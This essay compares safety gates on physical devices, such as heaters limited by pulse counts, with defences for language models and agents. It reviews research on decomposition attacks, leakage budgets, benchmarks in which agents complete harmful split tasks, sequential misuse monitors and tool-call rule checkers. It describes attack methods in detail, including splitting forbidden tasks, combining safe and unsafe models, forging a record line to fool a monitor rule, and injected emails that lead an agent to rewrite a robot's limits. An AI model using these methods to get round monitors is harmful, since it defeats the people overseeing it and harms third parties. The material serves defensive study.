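Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar formula, (1 − ε)ⁿ, to guarantee a minimum level of safety when the world model may be wrong. Their ε is the largest chance of an error at each step. Because ε is the smallest chance here, the formula gives a minimum risk of harm instead.

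Shen and colleagues also show that a violation is eventually certain if these minimum risks add up to infinity. If the risk halves each time, from 1 per cent to 0.5 to 0.25 and so on, the sum never exceeds 2 per cent and the agent may stay safe forever. A violation is eventually certain if the risks are 1 per cent, then a half, a third and a quarter of 1 per cent and so on, because their sum grows without limit. But if those are the exact risks, the chance of a violation reaches 50 per cent only after roughly 10³⁰ opportunities, so the formula for a fixed number of commands is more useful for a real device.

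In the formula, ε must be a minimum that holds in every case, which is much harder to measure than an average. The 12.4 per cent from the inbox experiment is an average over many tasks, and the risk in some of them may be close to zero, so it should not be used as ε.

If each action is checked before it runs, a violation also requires the check to fail. If an agent proposes a forbidden action once in 100 opportunities and the check misses one such action in 1,000, the risk per opportunity falls to 1 in 100,000. Over 10,000 opportunities, the chance of at least one violation is still about 10 per cent.

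### A used-up budget

A limit on a total lets a hostile sender block other people by using up the allowance. In the insulated vessel, an attacker can send sixteen permitted pulses, and the gate will then refuse the cook's first pulse because it is the seventeenth. If the gate uses a token bucket that holds one token and refills every 54 seconds, the attacker can keep everyone else out by sending one pulse every 54 seconds. Someone who buys pseudoephedrine with a stolen identity uses up the real owner's allowance, and the database will then block the owner from buying it for a cold.

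Refusing commands can cause harm. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that a self-driving car that keeps waiting at a junction avoids each immediate conflict but may end in deadlock or provoke other drivers to behave less predictably. An attacker who can make a gate refuse commands may be able to cause harm without getting any dangerous command through.

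Some of these attacks are easy to prevent. A gate should count only the commands it permits against the budget. If every refused request restarted a lockout, a sender could keep the device locked indefinitely by repeating the request. Commands that reduce the accumulated quantity, such as "off", "cool" or "brake", should not count against the budget, so that an attacker can't block them by exhausting it.

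The designer can also reserve part of the budget. If the remote controller may use only ten of the heater's sixteen pulses, six are always left for the person at the panel, though they may go to waste when nobody is there. The gate must also verify who sent each command. Otherwise, an attacker could pose as the person at the panel and use the reserved pulses. If each new sender gets its own share, an attacker could also use up the whole budget by creating false identities.

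Dividing the budget doesn't help if the attacker has already used the real margin. If sixteen hostile pulses have heated water to 58 °C, the gate should still refuse a seventeenth, because the water is as hot as if the cook had heated it. If the effect fades, the owner loses time. With metal fatigue, the attacker permanently shortens the part's life, and an override that lets the owner continue would add to the damage. The remedy then has to come earlier, by restricting who may send commands.

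### How much can a proof guarantee?

An invariant certificate proves that a device stays safe if it starts in a safe state, it responds to commands as the model predicts, the gate's readings or records are accurate, and every command passes through the gate. A heater missing from the shared list, a restored copy of old memory or a falsified thermometer breaks one of these conditions, even when the proof contains no mistake.

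Researchers disagree about how often such conditions can hold outside a computer. Tegmark and Omohundro are optimistic, writing that physical, digital and even social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems", and that precise guardrails can then constrain what those systems do. To stop a terrorist group from using AI to design and release a virus, for example, they propose that an AI would not produce a biochemical design unless the design was provably safe for humans, and that a DNA synthesizer would not run without a proof of safety.

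Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it. Biology has no complete set of rules from which to derive what a new molecule will do in a human body. Even with such rules, a prover would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson concluded that one could expect, at best, a guarantee about a rough approximation of the world over a short time.

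Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI accept part of this. Ammann agreed in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a guarantee depends on its model, but she argued that the model can cover one narrow use and allow for uncertainty, rather than describe the world completely. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework already stated its guarantees relative to a model, which is a weaker claim than Tegmark and Omohundro's and easier to defend.

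The heater shows that Dickson's objection matters most when a gate counts pulses instead of measuring the temperature. If someone pours out half the water, each pulse adds about 4.8 °C instead of 2.4 °C. A gate that counts pulses will still permit sixteen, which heat the water to about 96 °C, although the gate's proof contains no error. A gate with a thermometer permits a pulse only if the reading is at most 57.6 °C, so the water reaches at most about 62.4 °C.

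The counting gate needs a model that stays accurate over the whole sequence, but the gate with a thermometer measures the temperature again before each pulse, so its model only has to be accurate for one pulse. A guarantee that covers only a short time may therefore be enough for a device whose state a sensor can read and whose model overestimates the effect of each command. Many heaters, motors and valves meet both conditions.

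The gate can also test the model as it runs. Ma and colleagues argue that safety conclusions always depend on assumptions about a system's behavior and operating conditions, and that a machine should keep checking these assumptions and hold back when they fail. In the half-empty vessel, the first pulse would warm the water by twice the predicted amount, and the gate could stop there. But a machine can check only the assumptions its designer thought to include. Ma and colleagues note that if a model leaves out a hazard, refining its probability estimates will not reveal the hazard.

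Dickson's objection is much stronger for the DNA synthesizer. No sensor can measure how dangerous a new sequence would be to people, and no reliable model predicts it, so the gate lacks both of the things that answer the objection for the heater. It could still prove something narrower, such as that an order matches nothing on a list of known pathogens. That check would block some dangerous orders, but it would not show that the rest are safe.

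## Does the same failure appear when a forbidden task is split into harmless requests to a language model?

Language models have the same weakness when a safety check judges each request alone. Developers train models to refuse some tasks, and many also add filters, which are separate programs that block requests or answers they classify as harmful. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless, so none of them causes a refusal, and then combines the answers.

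### Where the idea comes from

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave an early account of the problem. A complicated text consists of simpler parts, so a user who knows how the parts fit together can ask for each one in a separate conversation. The filter then checks each part without the others or the plan that connects them. The researchers note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, where several robots together poison someone through acts that each seem innocent.

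Even if a filter allows only two different answers, they can stand for 0 and 1, and a long enough series of them can in principle convey any text. A filter that judges each answer alone can therefore rule out forbidden text completely only if it permits a single answer. Similarly, the first heater gate could keep the water below 60 °C permanently only by never letting the heater run.

In practice, the extreme case needs a model that follows complicated encoding instructions without mistakes and a filter that ignores those instructions. Any decomposition attack also requires the attacker to know how to divide the task and combine the answers. Someone who collected a forbidden text one letter at a time would already need to know the text, so they would learn nothing. The attack is most useful to someone who understands the outline of a task but lacks some of the pieces.

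Glukhov and colleagues concluded that providers should treat this as a computer security problem and control who has access to what, rather than rely on a better filter.

An attacker can also divide a task among several models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) considered an attacker with access to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that does not. The attacker can give the difficult but harmless parts of the task to the capable model and the easy but harmful parts to the weaker one. Such combinations produced vulnerable code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone. A developer who tests only the capable model would find nothing wrong, because it never produces anything harmful.

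### Measuring what leaks

A budget for answers would need a unit, just as the heater's budget is measured in degrees. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring how much closer a set of answers brings the attacker to forbidden knowledge, rather than asking whether an answer is forbidden.

Let *p*₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question before using the model, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

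p₁ × ln(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's belief has grown. The factor *p*₁ gives little weight to growth that leaves the attacker almost certainly wrong. If the probability rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 2. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent, the growth is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02.

Glukhov and colleagues measured this with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A small model acted as the attacker and could usually send about six questions to a larger model behind a filter. They compared decomposition, or splitting a forbidden request into harmless ones, with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model break its own rules. With one of the two attacking models, decomposition leaked an average of 0.95 on the biology questions, and the jailbreak leaked 0.43. The filter also flagged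 decomposition less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak.

Decomposition leaked more information in all four comparisons, although the difference in one of them could easily have been due to chance. The models date from 2024, and choosing the right option in a test is much easier than making something dangerous. The experiment is therefore better evidence that separate answers can together help with a forbidden task than of how much harm they can do.

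#### A budget for information

The same paper works out what a guarantee would require. Suppose a provider makes sure that no single answer leaks more than ε on average, whatever the question and whatever the attacker already believes. Over *k* questions, the leakage is then at most

k × ε + (a term for how the answers depend on each other).

If the second term is zero, the calculation is the same as for the heater with a fixed limit on each command. To keep the total leak from *k* answers within a budget *B*, the provider can allow each answer to leak at most *B* / *k*. The provider has to fix this limit in advance because the attacker can ask each question in a new conversation, where the check can't take earlier questions into account.

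The second term has no equivalent in the heater. Suppose someone hides a secret digit, 7, by adding a random digit, 4, and keeping only the last digit of the sum, 1. Someone who sees only the 4 or only the 1 learns nothing about the secret, but someone who sees both can recover it. The heater equivalent would be two pulses that each add no heat but together boil the water. Answers can also overlap, so asking the same question twice may reveal nothing new, while a second pulse always adds as much heat as the first.

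To show how a provider could enforce such a limit, Glukhov and colleagues describe a mechanism that returns the model's real answer with probability *t* and an empty answer otherwise. They set

t = ε / (the most that any single answer could leak),

or 1 if the result is larger than 1.

Suppose the worst single answer could leak 2, and the provider wants total leakage of at most 1 over 100 questions. Then ε is 0.01 and *t* is 0.005, so the model answers one question in 200, even for an honest user whose questions pass through this mechanism.

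That mechanism is crude, but the paper also proves a limit on how much a user can learn from any mechanism that meets the guarantee. Roughly, a user can learn a lot only if they want to know something different from what the attacker wants to know, or if the answers would push the attacker towards a harmless conclusion. A cook therefore loses little, but a doctor who studies infectious diseases may lose a lot, because the doctor and the attacker need some of the same facts.

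A counter removed this trade-off for the heater. A provider could remove it in the same way if it could keep an accurate running total of the information leaked to each person, but it would need to know what the person believed beforehand and what they had learned elsewhere.

### Splitting tasks for agents

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers divided a complex cyberattack into phases and subtasks and used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to carry them out over many interactions.

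Kothamasu and colleagues built the DecompBench test to measure how well agents resist such attacks. It contains 253 tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, code repositories, a messaging service and file storage. The tasks include data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. Each task is openly harmful as a whole but consists of steps that are ordinary on their own.

Another language model split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average. To check that the subtasks looked harmless, the researchers showed each one without its context to three guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The guard models labelled about 97 per cent of the subtasks harmless.

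Seven agents then attempted every task twice, once whole and once split:

| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Fully completed, six agents | At most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

A split task counted as refused if the agent refused any subtask, so the agents refused an even smaller share of the individual requests. When an agent did not finish a split task, it had usually made a mistake in using the software. Refusals caused between 3 and 32 per cent of these failures, depending on the agent.

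More capable models were not reliably safer or more dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than the older and smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the transcripts, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed the lower completion rates to overthinking rather than caution.

They also gave the undivided tasks to a small model with its safety training removed. It refused none of them, but they were too hard for it to complete. An attacker therefore benefits from splitting a task into harmless requests to a more capable model, as Jones and colleagues had argued.

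#### A test without memory

The researchers cleared each agent's conversation history between subtasks to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for each one. Each agent was therefore like the gate g(u), which decides from the command alone. Changes from earlier subtasks remained in the files and databases, just as heat remains in the water, but the agent had no record of making them.

DecompBench thus shows that checking works badly without memory. It does not measure how often the same agents would refuse if they received all the subtasks in one conversation. The tasks are also synthetic, and the researchers ran the largest models only once on each. But these limits are unlikely to explain the drop in refusals, which is large and consistent across the agents.

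### Monitors that read the history

The obvious remedy is a sequential monitor, which judges each new message or action together with those before it. Kothamasu and colleagues describe a version that Davis Brown and colleagues proposed in 2025. It stores each user's most recent requests and checks whether they together serve a harmful purpose. Defences that keep a record between requests are called stateful.

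A store of fixed size drops older requests, so it has the same weakness as a robot gate that receives only the last five actions. Kothamasu and colleagues raise the more serious objection that an attacker can use several accounts, or different models for different subtasks. Each store then contains too little to reveal the attacker's purpose, much as each pharmacy's paper log contained only one small purchase.

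In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues developed another sequential monitor and a set of harmful tasks that a model had split up and people had then checked. They found that monitors recognise a split task less well when unrelated harmless requests come between its parts, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026).

#### How much the history helps

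Pramod and colleagues turned those tasks into 582 harmful and 583 harmless transcripts of an agent at work. They compared monitors that read different amounts of each transcript. Every monitor gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and the researchers set the thresholds so that at most 10 per cent of harmless transcripts raised an alarm.

They also measured when each monitor first raised an alarm. For every harmful transcript they defined a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the final goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would have no basis, and one at message 71 would come too late.

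These are the results for four monitors that use the same model, Gemma 4:

| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful transcripts flagged | First alarm inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The current message only | 78% | 33% |
| The full history, judging the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| The full history, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotations from the history | 93% | 50% |

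The fairest comparison is between the first and third rows, because both monitors judge the agent's action and differ mainly in whether they read the history. Reading the history raised the share of harmful transcripts flagged from 78 to 94 per cent.

The monitor without memory still did far better than a heater gate without memory could, because a message, unlike a heater pulse, often contains some sign of its purpose. Some of the agent's messages also include its reasoning, which may help the monitor further.

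The last column is less encouraging, because even the best monitor raised its first alarm inside the harm window in only half of the harmful transcripts. In most of the others, the alarm came too early. An early alarm is better than a late one because it can still prevent the harm. But in a sample of these early alarms, Pramod and colleagues found that many came at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A monitor that stops people at that stage will also stop some who had no harmful plan.

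The monitor that judges the tasks together has the lowest figure partly because it often flags the user's message just before the agent's first harmful commitment, which counts as one message early. When the researchers allowed for this, it did about as well as the monitor that judges the agent's action. Other figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best threshold after the fact. When they set thresholds on separate transcripts, the share of first alarms inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

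#### Requests that the agent refused

In another test, Pramod and colleagues changed the harmful transcripts so that the agent refused instead of taking its first harmful action. No harm followed, so a monitor that judges the agent's actions should not have flagged these transcripts. With most of the models they tried, such monitors still flagged between 28 and 48 per cent of them.

A heater gate avoids this error by counting only the pulses it permits. The monitors' alarm is false if their purpose is to stop harmful actions, but a provider looking for suspicious users might still want it.

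The monitors also differed on prompt injection, in which harmful instructions reach the agent through something it reads, such as an email, rather than from the user. The monitor that judged the tasks together had the full history but could barely distinguish harmful transcripts from harmless ones. The monitor that judged the agent's current action distinguished them almost perfectly, which suggests that the full history is not enough if a monitor applies the wrong test to it.

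Giving a monitor more history does not always help either. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Josh Hills and colleagues (2026) in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that only received more of the history missed the task. The only monitor that caught it kept a running account of suspicious signs, somewhat like the cumulative-sum detector for a falsified thermometer.

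#### What a 10 per cent false-alarm rate means

Harmful conversations are probably rare in ordinary use. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and a monitor flags 96 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. It will flag 96 harmful conversations and almost 100,000 harmless ones, so about one flagged conversation in a thousand is harmful. A provider could not block every flagged user, so it would need a much stricter threshold or a second, more careful check.

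The true performance could be better or worse than these figures. A single language model wrote the transcripts and simulated the software, and other language models marked where each transcript first became harmful. Two models chose exactly the same message in 27 of 40 sampled transcripts. The main tests also did not include attackers who know about the monitor and try to avoid it.

### Exact rules for tool calls

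An agent acts by sending tool calls, which are commands to software such as "look up this order" or "send this email". Tool calls have fixed names and inputs, so a designer can write exact rules about their sequence, as they can for an industrial machine's commands.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues built a gate of this kind, called Agent-C, in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025). It keeps a trace of the agent's tool calls and their results, and uses a solver to test whether the next call would break a rule. One rule lets a shop's customer-service agent open an order only after confirming the customer's identity and checking that the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C resembles one of Schneider's security automata, except that it can also query the shop's records.

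Such queries matter because some rules depend on facts that are missing from the trace of the agent's calls. For example, the shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. If the agent has never looked up how the customer paid, the trace doesn't include that fact, so Agent-C gets it from the order.

If a call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate a different one. On simulated retail and airline tasks, agents using Agent-C followed the rules every time. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them in 77.4 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7 per cent. Agent-C also slightly increased the share of tasks completed correctly, from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Sonnet and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5.

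The gate blocks every call that breaks a written rule, so the perfect score is not very surprising. The result shows that exact rules need not make an agent less useful, but it does not show that they cover every way a customer could misuse the agent.

#### Rules without a history to apply them to

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used MonPoly, a log-checking program from David Basin and colleagues, to test rules of this kind on recorded attacks. Each of the five general rules requires approval before a risky action, such as deleting data or sending money.

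The rules flagged 71.8 per cent of 483 recorded attacks made up of individually harmless tool calls. In a second collection, they flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful prompt injections but also 29.3 per cent of the harmless runs, which is far too many false alarms for blocking actions automatically.

This was because only six of the 483 attacks included an approval step, and the second collection had none. Without approvals, the rule "sending money requires an earlier approval" flags every payment. Although the rule refers to history, in these recordings it works as a check on one command at a time.

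When the recordings did contain relevant history, rules based on it could separate harmful from harmless actions. Kekatos and colleagues describe two runs in which a banking agent calls the same tools in the same order to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions, while in the attack it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email.

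Narrowing the rule to flag only payments to unknown accounts cut the false-alarm rate on banking tasks from 44 to 24 per cent, but also cut the share of attacks detected from 79 to 70 per cent. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs. Across 700 harmless runs with many different models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none, because it is strictly narrower than the old one.

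#### A forged history

An attacker can try to defeat the rule about unknown accounts by making an account look known. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to the text that the agent reads. The line named the attacker's account and was formatted like an entry in the bank's records. This reversed the verdict in 94 per cent of the banking runs that the rule had flagged.

They then changed the rule so that an account counts as known only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made. The forged line stopped working in every run, and the rule detected as many attacks as before, with no increase in false alarms. An attacker who can tamper with the bank's own records could still get past it.

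The two versions of the rule give identical results when nobody tampers with the record, so a test without an attacker would have shown no reason to prefer the safer one.

Kekatos and colleagues also wrote rules for devices, such as allowing at most two commands to the same device in six hours. MonPoly applied these rules correctly, but the researchers tested them only on logs they had written themselves, because the recorded attacks did not include times. The test shows that MonPoly can express a rate limit, but not how often such a limit would stop an attack.

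Exact rules also can't detect harm that depends on what a text means. In about 29 per cent of the 483 attacks, the harm was in the content, such as a harmful message that the agent sent through an ordinary call. A rule can limit who receives an email, but someone or something has to read the email to decide whether it is a threat.

### How far the comparison with physical gates goes

Checks that ignore earlier commands fail for the same reason on a heater and on a language model, but accumulated heat can be measured in standard units, while accumulated meaning has no agreed unit. The leakage formula comes closest, but its result depends on what the attacker already believes. An answer that adds nothing to an expert's knowledge may give a beginner the information they lacked. The experiments could calculate leakage because each question had a short list of possible answers and the attacker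 was a program whose beliefs the researchers could read. When a person asks for advice, a provider has no such list and can't read the person's beliefs.

Heat also dissipates according to a known law, whereas an attacker who might forget earlier answers can write them down. A limit of ten requests an hour therefore delays an attacker who needs thirty answers by only a few hours. Rate limits do not cap the total information an attacker can collect, but they may still be worthwhile because they give a provider time to notice a pattern.

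The accumulated quantity is also in a different place. Heat stays in the vessel, where a thermometer can measure it even if a second heater or a lost record has made the count wrong. The model's answers accumulate in the attacker's files, which the provider cannot measure. The provider therefore has to rely on a count, which covers only what passed through its own system.

That count may be badly incomplete. A device normally receives every command that affects it, and its designer can often route them all through a single check. A model provider may see only one account's share of an attack. It can try to link accounts that belong to the same person, but it has no record of what that person asks another company's model or a model on their own computer. Providers could in theory share a count, as pharmacies do for pseudoephedrine, but they would have to exchange private conversations and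 agree on what they mean, while pharmacies only need to add up grams.

Intent also matters much more for requests to a language model. The heater gate can ignore the sender's purpose, but the same set of answers about locks may help a locksmith or a burglar. A monitor that can't tell them apart must either refuse the locksmith or risk helping the burglar. To do better, it has to infer what the user wants, and a dishonest user will try to mislead it.

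The heater's designer can prove that no permitted sequence takes the water above 60 °C, provided that the model of the heater and the sensor are accurate. Nobody can prove anything similar about a monitor that judges meaning, because nobody has written down exactly which conversations are harmful. Researchers can only measure how often the monitor is right on a sample of conversations, and that rate may not hold against an attacker who searches for the monitor's mistakes.

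Tool calls fall somewhere in between. The rule "The total of all bookings stays within 2,000 euros" is as exact as a temperature limit, and the Airlock can enforce it by proof, but "The agent does not help with fraud" is vague. A designer can often replace part of a vague rule with exact ones, as the shop did with its refund rule, and leave only the rest to a monitor's judgement.

### Agents that control devices

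The two problems can occur together when a language model sends commands to a machine. A user could split a harmful physical task into requests that the model accepts, and the model could turn each request into commands that the machine's gate permits.

In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested coding agents that control a robot arm by writing and running programs. They point out that such an agent can combine individually harmless calls into a harmful result. Their test, ArmedAgent, has 36 tasks. In some, the user asks for something harmful. In others, an ordinary request is dangerous because of what is in front of the robot, or a harmful instruction is hidden in something the agent reads. Nobody split the tasks up to avoid a refusal, so they were not decomposition attacks. The three OpenAI models did not refuse any of the tasks, and they reached an unsafe result in 72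 to 94 per cent of attempts, depending on the model and its settings.

GPT-6 Astra reached unsafe results more often when it had more time to reason: the rate rose from 72 per cent at its lowest setting to 94 per cent at its highest. The model also completed all five tasks that the researchers ran on a real robot arm, once each. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the problem also occurs outside the simulator.

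A gate on the device can still prevent physical, measurable harm when the model fails to detect the plan. The heater gate works however a user divides the task among conversations, accounts or models, because all the pulses must reach the same water and the gate can measure its temperature. In one ArmedAgent example, the agent turns on an induction cooker with an empty pot on it. A temperature limit in the cooker would work whether the instruction came from a careless user, an attacker or a hidden line in an email.

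Such a gate would not help with every task in the test. On the real arm, the agent wiped a bare memory module with a wet tissue and wrote a profane line on a whiteboard. Neither task requires unusual force, speed or energy. The harm depends on what the object is or what the words mean, so preventing it requires the kind of judgement that researchers can only measure.

The designer of the device's gate also has to store its limits, like the record of past commands, where the agent cannot change them. In another example, an email falsely states that one of the arm's joints can turn only 40 degrees. The agent changes the limit in the robot's settings file from 320 degrees to 40, and the arm can no longer reach much of its workspace. This change only makes the robot less useful, but the same file can also hold speed limits, and an agent that can lower a limit can presumably raise one. A gate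 that reads its limits from that file would then enforce the attacker's numbers on every later command.
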